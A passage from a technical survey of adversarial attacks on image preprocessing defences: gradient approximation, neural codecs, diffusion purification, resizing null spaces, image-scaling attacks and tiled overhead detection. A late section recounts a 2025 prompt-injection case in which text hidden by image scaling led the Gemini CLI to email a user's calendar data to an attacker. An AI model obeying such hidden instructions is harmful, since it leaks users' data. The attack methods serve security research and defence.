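The attacker runs the current picture $\hat x$ through the real step $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed picture, and then applies that gradient to the unprocessed picture as if $g$ were absent. When $g$ changes the picture too much for this to work, the attacker can use the gradient of a smooth approximation of $g$ instead. Athalye and colleagues call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The straight-through estimator in *MetaCloak-JPEG* is its simplest case.

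Reducing pixel values to 3 bits shows why such a crude gradient works. The eight levels are about 36 steps apart, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and the true gradient is zero. The approximate gradient shows which way each value should move. If the attacker moves every value by 8 steps in that direction, about 22% of them cross a threshold and jump by 36. The average change after rounding is therefore 8 steps in the direction the attacker wanted.

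The smooth approximation should replace the real step only in the backward pass, when the gradient is computed. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. Similarly, Phan and colleagues' attacks worked on a proxy image signal processor (ISP) but failed on the real hardware.

Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation against Guo's random crops, and backward pass differentiable approximation against bit reduction and JPEG. They combined the two methods against smoothing and quilting. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attacks reduced accuracy behind the strongest defence to 0%, and the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen every time.

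Athalye and colleagues did this at the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered, whose length was 1% of the picture's. They report the root-mean-square change as 0.05 of the pixel range in their text and 0.005 in their table. Only 0.005 fits, because 0.05 would require pixel values averaging 5 on a scale that ends at 1. The change was therefore about 1.3 steps out of 255, a sixth of the size in the table above. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

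### Signs of a hidden gradient

The 2018 paper also lists symptoms of a misleading gradient that a tester can look for. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so the gradient is misleading if ignoring the defence works better than following its gradient. Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks for a similar reason. A very large perturbation bound should raise the attack's success rate to 100%, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Something is also wrong with the gradient if random guessing finds a perturbation that a gradient-based attack missed.

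Athalye and colleagues say a defence that passes these checks must also face an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. If the defenders then change the defence, the attack must account for the change. Testers should try several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. Making an attack slower, so that it takes ten seconds instead of one, does not make the model more robust.

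### Steps that rebuild the picture

Two of the defences broken in 2018 used a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. PixelDefend replaced each input with a nearby picture to which its model assigned a higher probability. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at a bound of 8/255, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under their attack, but they tested it only on handwritten digits.

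Newer generative models are far better, and researchers have tried the idea again with neural codecs and diffusion models. A neural codec uses one network to turn the picture into a short list of rounded numbers and another to rebuild it. Developers train the two together to minimise something like

$$\text{file size} + \lambda D - \beta R,$$

where $D$ is the average difference from the original picture and $R$ is realism, which measures how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural pictures. Suppose the codec has discarded the texture of some leaves. A decoder trained only to keep $D$ low tends to fill the gap with a blur, because a blur is never very wrong. A decoder also trained for realism makes up some leaves.

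Diffusion purification also generates new detail. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images in many small steps. To purify an image, the program adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. Unlike JPEG, which discards detail without replacing it, these methods fill in plausible detail, which should suit a classifier trained on natural photographs.

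### HiFiC and ELIC against JPEG

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, by Räber, Plesner and colleagues, compared JPEG with two neural codecs, ELIC and HiFiC. ELIC is trained to keep the image close to the original, and HiFiC is also trained to make it look realistic. Each codec was placed in front of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a classifier that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The main test used the 3,925 validation images of Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. The attack ran for ten steps and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

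| Codec | ResNet-50, codec ignored | ResNet-50, codec modelled | ViT, codec ignored | ViT, codec modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | – | 0.6% | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98.5% | 21.0% | 56.5% | 4.1% |
| ELIC | 98.1% | 29.3% | 96.8% | 19.6% |
| HiFiC | 96.2% | 20.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |

JPEG and two neural codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, all protected ResNet-50 almost perfectly against attacks that ignored the codec, but JPEG left the ViT vulnerable. Attacks that used gradients through the codec reduced accuracy below 30% for every combination of codec and model. With the perturbation bound set to 4/255 instead, ResNet-50's accuracy was 54% with ELIC, 38% with HiFiC and 29% with JPEG.

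Räber and colleagues conclude that learned compression is a better defence than JPEG, but their results at different quality settings suggest that much of the difference comes from how strongly each codec compresses. In the main test, ELIC and HiFiC used about 0.15 bits per pixel and JPEG used 0.78. Under the attack that ignored the codec, the ViT was 92.5% accurate with JPEG at quality 10 (0.48 bits per pixel), 92.1% with HiFiC's medium setting (0.43) and only 67.5% with ELIC (0.42). At similar file sizes, the neural codecs were therefore no better than JPEG at removing this kind of perturbation. Their advantage is that they can compress much further while keeping the picture recognisable, at least when there are only ten easy categories.

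Räber and colleagues also ran images through a codec several times in a row. After five rounds of JPEG, ResNet-50 was more than 90% accurate against perturbations of 8/255, even though the attack used gradients through all five rounds. This looked like a strong defence that needed little compute.

### Whether realism resists attack

Later in 2025, the same four researchers showed in *Keep It Real* that repeated JPEG compression took little computation but was a weak defence. They compressed ImageNet images with JPEG 50 times. ResNet-50 was 67.9% accurate when they computed the perturbation through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% accurate when they computed it through a single round and tested it against all 50. The 50 rounds had made the attacker's gradient less useful without removing perturbations much better than one round does.

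They then tested several neural codecs more carefully. One of them, CRDR, has a realism setting, so they could compare two versions of the same codec. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy at a bound of 4/255, mostly with ten attack steps. The last three columns cover chain-aware attacks, which differ in how they obtain the gradient.

| Codec | Clean pictures | Codec ignored | Codec's own gradient | Codec treated as absent in the gradient | Gradient of a trained imitation |
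|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior, a codec trained without regard to realism, shows the clearest symptom on the 2018 list. The attack that follows its gradient does not reduce accuracy, while the attack that ignores the codec reduces it by 30 points. A tester who ran only the standard white-box attack would have concluded that Hyperprior was almost perfectly robust. When the attack uses the gradient of an imitation of the codec, accuracy drops to 1%.

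For CRDR, by contrast, the attack that uses the codec's own gradient is the most effective of the three, as expected if that gradient is sound. High realism more than doubles the accuracy that remains after the attack. *Keep It Real* concludes that realism makes a codec inherently harder to attack and that hidden gradients do not explain the effect.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Ten steps are too few for this defence. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, more steps steadily lowered the accuracy of high-realism CRDR:

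| Attack steps | Bound 4/255 | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Almost half of the apparent resistance at 4/255 arose only because the attack stopped too early. The rest seems more reliable, since increasing the steps from 100 to 400 lowered accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy also falls towards zero at the largest bound, which would not happen if the gradient were useless.

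Two results suggest that CRDR still partly hides the gradient. The classification error fluctuated about six times as much between nearby images with either version of CRDR as with no codec. At 8/255, the attack on high-realism CRDR also became slightly stronger when it used the gradient from a less realistic setting of the same codec, which would not have helped if the original gradient were perfectly informative.

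The classifier is also less accurate on low-realism CRDR images before any attack. After 400 steps at 4/255, high realism kept 31% of the clean accuracy and low realism kept 17%, so high realism still has an advantage, but a smaller one than in the raw figures. The same advantage appears within another adjustable codec, MRIC, and between HiFiC and the related Hyperprior. It does not hold across unrelated codecs, since ELIC did better than the more realistic HiFiC at 4/255 on both classifiers. The team ran each experiment once.

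They suggest that realism helps because the output stays close to the classifier's training data and because invented detail covers the remaining perturbation. Under attack, the perturbations followed the edges of objects, and the codec seemed to keep the attacker from spreading noise evenly over the picture, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

*Keep It Real* also reports that eleven adversarially trained classifiers were 58% to 71% accurate at 4/255 without a codec, which may matter more to somebody choosing a defence. Most of these networks are larger than ResNet-50, so the comparison with CRDR is uneven. But adding CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven, on clean pictures and at every bound. The codec may discard features that those classifiers had learned to rely on.

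### Diffusion purification under attack

If realism makes a defence robust, diffusion models should resist attacks better than these codecs, because they produce more realistic pictures. They are also hard to test. According to *Keep It Real*, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim broke a well-known diffusion defence in 2023 and proposed an improved one, but tested it only with the attack that had broken its predecessor. They reported 42% accuracy at 4/255. Their defence takes more than an hour to process 100 pictures on a good graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

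The Zürich team first attacked the defence using a trained imitation of it. At 8/255, this did not lower accuracy, which was 69% under attack and 68% without it. They then attacked a faster version of the defence, with nine diffusion steps, by computing gradients through all nine and averaging over the random noise. Accuracy on 64 pictures that had been labelled correctly fell to 28% on average. After including pictures that the system gets wrong without an attack, they estimated overall accuracy at about 20%.

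The failure of the first attack was therefore weak evidence for the defence. The 20% is above the 9% for CRDR at the same bound and number of steps, which hints that diffusion resists better, but with only 64 pictures the uncertainty is several points. Only 9 of the 64 pictures stayed correct at every step of the attack, a pessimistic count because the purifier's randomness causes some errors by itself. The test took two data-centre processors two days, so few people will repeat it on thousands of pictures, but by the 2018 standard, long computing time does not count as protection against a patient attacker.

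### Re-rendering through a camera

In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide defend a model by estimating the raw sensor data that could have produced a picture and rendering a new picture from it. Raw data has one colour value per pixel instead of three, so the conversion discards much of a perturbation. The rendering includes a conventional camera pipeline with no usable gradient, which they added to block attacks that need one.

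The 2018 critique targeted this kind of design. Most of the attacks in the paper's main results are computed on the classifier alone, so those results show only that re-rendering removes perturbations designed without regard to the processing chain. The exception is the 2018 approximation attack, under which accuracy was 38.9% with ResNet-101 and 36.4% with Inception v3, compared with 0% for Guo's defences.

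Those two figures come from a version of the defence that Zhang and colleagues had modified to withstand the approximation attack. Under the standard Athalye and colleagues set in 2018, the next attack should target that modified version. It could use a retrained proxy for the whole pipeline, like those Phan and Heide built for camera hardware. The supplement to *All You Need is RAW* adds a "super-white box attack", so the defence faced more than one informed attack. But the main results still fall short of the 2018 standard, and 38.9% is best read as an upper limit on accuracy against a determined attacker.

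### What a rebuilt picture costs the user

High-realism CRDR greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. In the Zürich team's tests, ResNet-50 labelled 80.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly without a codec and 61.7% with CRDR. To get the codec's protection, a user would have to accept about 19 more errors per hundred clean pictures, even if no attack ever came.

Invented detail is a separate problem, and it matters most when a picture will serve as evidence. Quilting builds the whole picture from pieces of other photographs. Detail invented by a codec designed for realistic output is harder to notice, so an analyst checking whether a vehicle is parked under some trees could be studying leaves that the decoder generated. Diffusion purification is also random, and three runs on the same input gave visibly different pictures.

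Inspecting the reconstructed image won't reliably reveal tampering either. When the Zürich team attacked high-realism CRDR, the attack could change the texture the decoder generated, and the result still looked realistic to a person. Poorer codecs tend to fail visibly. After three rounds of compression, ELIC left black and red blotches, and HiFiC's lowest quality setting washed out most of the colour.

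It is sensible to give the rebuilt copy only to the model and keep the received file for people. An analyst then has to check every detection against the received file, because the model may have detected something that exists only in the copy. This keeps the purifier from altering the evidence, but the received file still contains any perturbation, so running a second, unprotected model on it is not an independent check.

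## Resizing to the model's input size

A model with a fixed input size needs a resizer, while a defender can leave out a purifier or a codec. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked at the cameras NVIDIA recommended for its sample self-driving models, which take 200 by 66 pixel images. The cameras' output ranged from 320 by 240 to 1,928 by 1,208 pixels, and none matched the models' input size. Shrinking these images to fit discards most of their pixel values. Because the operation is linear, anyone who knows the settings can work out exactly which changes it removes.

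### The matrix and its null space

Write the pixels of the large image as a column of numbers $x_o$ and those of the small image as $x_m$. Then

$$x_m = M x_o,$$

where each row of $M$ holds the weights for one output pixel. Going from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, $M$ has 50,176 rows and 1,048,576 columns for each colour channel. At least 998,400 dimensions of the large image therefore lie in the null space, whatever the filter.

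The filter determines what those dimensions look like. Take a row of four pixels that shrinks to two. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies some pixels and drops the rest, while averaging combines them in pairs:

$$M_{\text{nearest}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{average}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

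Both null spaces have two dimensions. With nearest neighbour, the second and fourth pixels can take any value without affecting the output. With averaging, every pixel affects the output, and a change leaves the output the same only if it cancels within each pair.

The usual filters fall between these extremes. Sitawarin and colleagues give the number of non-zero weights per output pixel for the first three filters in the table. The shares are derived from those numbers for a reduction from 1,024 to 224.

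| Filter | Source pixels per output pixel | Share of source pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 5% (one in 21) |
| Bilinear, no antialiasing | 4 | 19% |
| Bicubic, no antialiasing | 16 | 77% |
| Area averaging | about 21 | 100% |

The bicubic figure overstates how many pixels meaningfully affect the result, because many of those pixels get very little weight. Antialiasing widens the filter in proportion to the reduction. At this ratio, an antialiased bilinear filter spans about nine pixels in each direction instead of two, so it skips none. Programs differ on whether "bilinear" includes antialiasing, so a tester has to check the implementation as well as the name.

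### What an attacker loses by ignoring the resizer

In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin and colleagues ran their label-only attacks against ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 5,000 queries per picture. They measured the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to cause an error, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A shorter perturbation means a stronger attack. These are the results for HopSkipJump, the strongest of the attacks that counted any wrong label as a success.

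| Step before the classifier | Attack unaware of it | Attack aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, 512 to 224 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

HopSkipJump starts from a picture that the system already mislabels and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then sends the system many copies with small random changes and averages those changes according to the returned labels to roughly estimate the gradient. When a nearest-neighbour resizer comes before the model, 20 of every 21 pixels have no effect on any label. The average in those pixels is noise, but the attack adds it to the picture anyway because the labels don't identify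 the ignored pixels.

A simple calculation predicts how much larger the perturbation must be to have the same effect after resizing. If it spreads evenly over all the dimensions of the large image, only 224²/1,024² of its squared length, or about 4.8%, reaches the model. The perturbation must therefore be longer by a factor of 1,024/224, or about 4.57. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.57 gives 16.5, which matches what Sitawarin and colleagues measured. For images of 512 pixels, the same calculation gives 8.2, and the measured value is 8.1.

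The aware attack avoids the waste by doing the search at the model's own size. It shrinks the picture first and submits the small version, which the system's resizer leaves unchanged. Once the attack has found a small adversarial image $x_m^{\text{adv}}$, it computes the smallest change to the large image that shrinks to it:

$$\delta_o = M^{+}\big(x_m^{\text{adv}} - x_m\big).$$

$M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. Many changes to the original image can produce the required change in the resized one, and $M^{+}$ gives the shortest. For nearest-neighbour resizing, it puts each change on the one pixel that the resizer copies. If the resizer averages two pixels and the output has to rise by 8, $M^{+}$ raises both pixels by 8, a change of Euclidean length 11.3. Raising one pixel by 16 would also work, but that change has length 16.

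The same reasoning explains why an aware attacker still needs a longer change when the resizing is bilinear. The change must be twice as long as in the small image where an output pixel draws equally on four source pixels, but only slightly longer where it draws mostly on one. Over the positions that occur in a reduction from 1,024 to 224, the factor averages about 1.57, which predicts a length of 5.7. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 6.0.

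An attacker who does not know about the resizing cannot make up for it with more queries. The researchers tested budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries with QEBA, a related attack designed to produce one particular wrong label. The unaware version stopped improving at about 10,000 queries and never did as well as the aware version. The pattern also held on two other classifiers.

However, these lengths overstate the protection that resizing provides. A length of 3.6 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a root-mean-square change of about 2.4 steps out of 255. A length of 16.5 in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is also about 2.4 steps, because the change is spread over 21 times as many pixels. The unaware attack therefore needs a much longer perturbation but not a more visible one, and would show hardly any loss of strength if measured by a perturbation bound ($\epsilon$).

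An attacker who has the model's weights and the resizing matrix $M$ does not have this problem. The gradient with respect to the large image is $M^{\top}$ times the gradient at the model's input, so it is zero at every pixel that resizing ignores.

### Rounding, JPEG and several steps in a row

Searching at the model's input size does not work for steps that round their output, including JPEG. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues ran each random change through their own copy of the step before sending it, so the queries differed only in ways that survive the step. They also computed gradients through the step, using Shin and Song's approximation for JPEG.

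Against JPEG at quality 60, the aware attack needed a perturbation of length 1.5, less than half of what it needed with no compression. Rounding can enlarge a small change, and compression may already have brought some pictures close to an error. The result also depends on tuning. The table reports the best of several attack settings, with which knowing about the compression shortens the perturbation by five sixths. With the default settings, the length is 29.2 for the unaware attack and 22.2 for the aware one, a reduction of about a quarter.

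Real systems chain several processing steps, and designing the attack to account for them helped less in this case. The next table gives results for the QEBA attack, which needs a perturbation of length 19.1 when there is no processing.

| Steps | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Resize 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits | 122.4 | 97.9 |
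| Resize 1,024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 153.7 |
| Resize 512 to 224, round to 6 bits | 89.8 | 49.0 |

When resizing or JPEG compression was used alone, attackers who knew about it avoided nearly all of the increase in perturbation length. When resizing, cropping and JPEG were combined, they avoided about half. Part of the remaining increase comes from measuring length over a larger image. A length of 153.7 is a root-mean-square change of about 22 intensity levels, which is still easy to see, compared with 13 for the attack on the classifier without preprocessing.

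The likely reason is that a single rounding step at the end of the chain forces the attack to search the full-size image, which has 21 times as many dimensions. The result is a weak basis for relying on long chains, because an attacker with gradients would not need this search. Even without gradients, 5,000 queries may have been too few for the longer chains, since the advantage of the aware attack on JPEG alone grew from 1.1 times at 500 queries to 2.5 times beyond 10,000.

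It is not hard for an attacker to find out how a model preprocesses images. Sitawarin and colleagues identified common resize, crop and JPEG settings on publicly hosted models with tens to hundreds of queries.

### When resizing creates the harmful image

Resizing hinders the attacks described so far, but Xiao and colleagues used it to carry one out. They made a picture of 672 by 224 pixels that looks like a sheep to a person. When Caffe, a deep-learning framework, shrank it to 224 by 224, it became a picture of a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf". Baidu's online classification service labelled a similar picture "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The researchers also report success against services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent.

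Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the attacker's problem as follows. Given a source image $S$ (the sheep) and a target $T$ (the wolf), find

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \leq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance and every pixel must stay within the normal range. Common libraries shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, so the scaling is a product of matrices, $L\,(S+\Delta)\,R$, and the attacker can solve for one direction at a time, column by column.

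The formula does not involve the model, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the output size. After resizing, the network receives a normal picture of a wolf and labels it correctly, so a classifier hardened against adversarial perturbations gives the same answer.

Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the way scaling combines sampling with smoothing. The scaler moves a window along the image in steps equal to the reduction ratio and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. If the step is longer than the window, the scaler skips the pixels between windows. In their example, nine source pixels shrink to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six source pixels don't affect the output.

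The attacker therefore changes the pixels that the scaler reads to show the wolf and leaves the rest showing the sheep. When nearest-neighbour scaling reduces an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, it keeps about one pixel in 21. Changing each of those pixels by 100 brightness levels shifts the average brightness of its neighbourhood by only about 5. From a normal viewing distance that looks like slight grain, but the small image contains the full change of 100.

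Xiao and colleagues confirmed the attack in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch for nearest-neighbour, bilinear (usually the default) and bicubic scaling. They had not yet tried area averaging or Lanczos, a wider filter, which they described as complex and rarely used.

### Antialiasing as a defence

Area averaging makes the attack visible. It gives every source pixel in a block the same small weight, so to change an output pixel by 100 the attacker must raise the average of the whole block by 100, and a person would see the wolf. Quiring and colleagues found that when the pixels with high weights are close together, the attacker can still produce the target, but the large image no longer passes for the source. Antialiased filters also make the attack harder to hide because they spread the weight over more pixels. According to BIFOLD's *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, a summary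 from the institute where one of the researchers works, the team identified a few existing algorithms that withstand the attack.

For systems that cannot change their scaler, Quiring and colleagues proposed first repairing the pixels the scaler will read, which leaves most of the image unchanged. They report that this still worked against attackers who knew about it. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes detecting attack images instead, arguing that the two remedies are incompatible with some existing scaling algorithms and can degrade the image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole scaled image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector, and strong performance when only small parts change.

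None of this does much against an ordinary adversarial perturbation. To raise one pixel of the model's input by 8 steps under area averaging, an attacker can raise all 21 source pixels in the block by 8. The perturbation's Euclidean length is 4.57 times what it would be with nearest neighbour, but no pixel changes by more than 8, so it stays within the same 8/255 bound. It also consists of coarse blocks instead of isolated dots. Averaging erases only fine patterns, which an attacker who knows about it would avoid. This fits Lu and colleagues' results with stop signs, where only the tiny single-image perturbations failed to survive resizing.

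Attackers can also combine the two methods. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) treat the scaler and the model as a single target. Sitawarin and colleagues tested that attack against nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,024 pixels. It was nearly as good as their own attack at causing any error, needing a perturbation of length 3.9 compared with 3.7. It was much weaker at producing a chosen wrong label, needing 112.6 compared with 33.3.

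### Hidden instructions in 2025

Many newer models accept images of various sizes, but scaling attacks can still work if the software around the model shrinks large uploads. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes the security company's attacks on products that pass images to large language models. The user sees a harmless picture, and written instructions become legible only after the software shrinks it. The model may then follow the instructions as if the user had written them, which is known as prompt injection.

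The most serious demonstration was on the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded a picture, text hidden in it through image scaling made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The assistant sent the data through Zapier, a service that links applications. The researchers had used the default configuration of Zapier's connector, which approves every action without asking, so the user had no chance to refuse.

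Trail of Bits also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another AI assistant. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user saw a different image from the one the model received. The researchers first had to send test patterns to each product to work out its scaling algorithm.

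This is good evidence that the attack worked on named products in August 2025. It includes no success rates, so it does not show how reliable the attack was. The company says the problem extends "far beyond" the products it documented, but does not list the others. The products may also have changed since.

The company prefers to limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking images altogether, or else to show users the image that the model will receive. Unlike Quiring and colleagues, it does not recommend looking for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm, partly because attacks are not limited to the three common algorithms. It considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This also covers plain low-contrast writing, which a hurried user may miss and which can pass through any resizer. The choice of resizing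 algorithm matters more for a classifier, because it takes no actions that a user could confirm.

### Images that become identical

A scaling attack makes the small image differ from the large one. The null space also allows two visibly different large images to produce the same small one. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *Certified Interface Aliases* to test vision-language models. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two. A person asked to count the marks would give a different answer for each image, but the resized arrays are bit-for-bit identical.

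An exact match is harder to achieve in practice than in algebra because pixel values are whole numbers, so fractional solutions must be rounded. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried 72 rounded patterns, and each left about 1% of the output values unequal. They succeeded by searching for whole-number patterns that the resizer maps to exactly zero, which was possible because many resizers store their weights as whole numbers.

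When an antialiased bilinear filter halves an image, for example, each output pixel weights four neighbouring columns by 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Changing four columns by +20, −60, +60 and −20 adds

$$\frac{1 \cdot 20 - 3 \cdot 60 + 3 \cdot 60 - 1 \cdot 20}{8} = 0.$$

The output pixels on either side each depend on only two of these columns, and those changes also cancel (3 × 20 − 1 × 60 = 0). The researchers repeated this pattern across selected rows to draw a striped mark that is clearly visible at full size but disappears after resizing.

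Patterns of this kind exist for every whole-number resizer if the image is wide enough, but their pixel changes have to fit within the 255 steps of an ordinary image. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 20 cases, each combining a released model's bicubic resizer with a stated input and output size. They could construct a pair for 17, all of which shrank the image by a whole-number factor (2, 3, 4 or 6). The other three shrank it by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5. At 1.5, the pattern would have to change at least one pixel by more than 10 billion steps.

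As predicted, all 45 pairs that the team built for three real vision-language systems matched after processing. Twenty of these were for a system that uses nine tiles and a thumbnail, so the pattern had to vanish under two different reductions. None of 147 control images matched. The team could compare the models' internal scores on 18 pairs, and the difference was exactly zero.

When a model miscounts marks, accuracy figures normally can't show whether the marks failed to reach it or it failed to use them. Here the arrays are identical, which proves that the evidence was lost before it reached the model. Every model therefore gives the same answers to both images, or the same distribution of answers if it chooses them at random, and its average accuracy over the pair is exactly 50%. Longer reasoning or an instruction to look again cannot improve on that. The system needs different pixels,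 for instance from a closer crop, and even those don't guarantee a correct answer. With a higher-resolution crop from the centre of the image, results improved on 13 of 80 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and got worse on 7.

The proof applies to constructed pairs, and natural images seldom meet its conditions. None of 200 benchmark images had an original size that would be reduced by a whole-number factor. After Cakiroglu and colleagues resized the images to meet this condition, they could build pairs from 48 of them, and the marks were clearly legible in 8 of those. Saving a constructed image as a JPEG can also break the match, because compression changes the pixels before resizing. The experiment does not measure how often resizing causes ordinary errors by removing evidence.

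It is even less informative about attacks. A change in the null space has no effect on the model's output, which makes it the opposite of an adversarial perturbation. The model's answer becomes wrong only because the full-size picture now shows something else, and a person can see the difference. Someone could use the method to add a mark that people notice and the model misses, but not to change the model's output.

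The count of 17 out of 20 therefore does not measure how many systems are vulnerable. Area averaging resists scaling attacks but still has exact matches. At a reduction of 2, adding 1 to one column and subtracting 1 from the next is enough to produce one. The three configurations without exact matches are not safe either. They still discard most of the image's dimensions, and an adversarial perturbation made of coarse blocks passes through them much as it does through the other 17.

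## Large overhead scenes cut into tiles

One sheet of the Minnesota farmland survey is about 11,600 pixels long. If an analyst shrank it to 1,024 pixels for a detector, a car 4.5 metres long would go from 7.5 pixels to less than one. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on drone photographs, detectors found almost nothing that measured less than about 6 pixels at their input. Software for overhead images therefore often cuts the scene into tiles and runs the detector on each one.

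The other reason for tiling is memory. Becker and colleagues also used DOTA, a public collection of aerial images several thousand pixels wide. Training a detector on whole images at 3,072 pixels needed more memory than their graphics card had, even with only two images at a time. On these images, tiling (with their own way of merging the results) beat the best whole-image detector by 4.3 to 5.6 points of mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100. On the drone photographs, which are only about 1,360 pixels wide, training on whole images at a higher resolution beat ordinary tiling, so a tester can't assume that every overhead system cuts its images into tiles.

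### Resampling before the first cut

Software usually resamples a scene before cutting it into tiles. A map projection turns positions on the curved earth into positions on a flat grid. The pixels of two projections rarely line up, so converting an image from one projection to another means interpolating between the old pixels.

A perturbation might consist of faint vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately 8 brightness steps too bright and 8 too dark. Under linear interpolation, a new pixel that falls exactly on an old one keeps the full 8 steps, one a quarter of the way to the next pixel keeps 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4, and one halfway keeps none. A rotation of one degree, which a change of projection can easily cause, shifts the sampling point sideways by one pixel every 57 rows, so the stripes fade out and return about nine times between the top and bottom of a 512-pixel tile. Stripes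 ten pixels wide would weaken only at their edges. Interpolation is linear, like resizing, so an attacker who knows both pixel grids can account for it when computing a perturbation.

Many satellites also record one sharp greyscale band and several coarser colour bands, which ground software combines in a step called pan-sharpening. A simple method enlarges the colour bands to match the sharp band $P$ and then rescales each colour value $C$:

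$$C' = C \cdot \frac{P}{(R+G+B)/3}.$$

Suppose all the bands have the value 100 and a perturbation adds 8 to red, green and blue. Their average also rises to 108, so the ratio cancels the change and the sharpened values are still 100. If the perturbation adds 8 to red alone, red becomes about 105 and the other two about 97. A change to the sharp band affects all three colours. Other sharpening methods treat perturbations differently, so these numbers only illustrate how much the result can depend on which band the attacker alters.

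The survey *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) lists two attacks in which a neural network sharpens the picture and makes it adversarial at the same time. An attacker would presumably need control of the ground software to use them.

### Tile size, overlap and merging

A plain grid cuts through any object on a boundary, so neighbouring tiles usually overlap. For a scene of length $L$, tiles of length $T$ and an overlap of $V$ pixels, the number of tiles along one side is

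$$n = \left\lceil \frac{L-V}{T-V} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A Minnesota sheet of 8,000 by 11,600 pixels needs 368 tiles of 512 pixels without overlap, or 630 if they overlap by a quarter.

Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel introduced SAHI, a free tiling tool that works with existing detectors, in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022). The table gives the settings from their experiments and from those of Becker and colleagues.

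| Study | Images | Tile, pixels | Overlap | Detector input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyon and colleagues | VisDrone (drone) | 640 | 25% | Enlarged tile |
| Akyon and colleagues | xView (satellite) | 400 | 25% | Enlarged tile |
| Becker and colleagues | VisDrone (drone) | 512 | 30% | 1,024 pixels |
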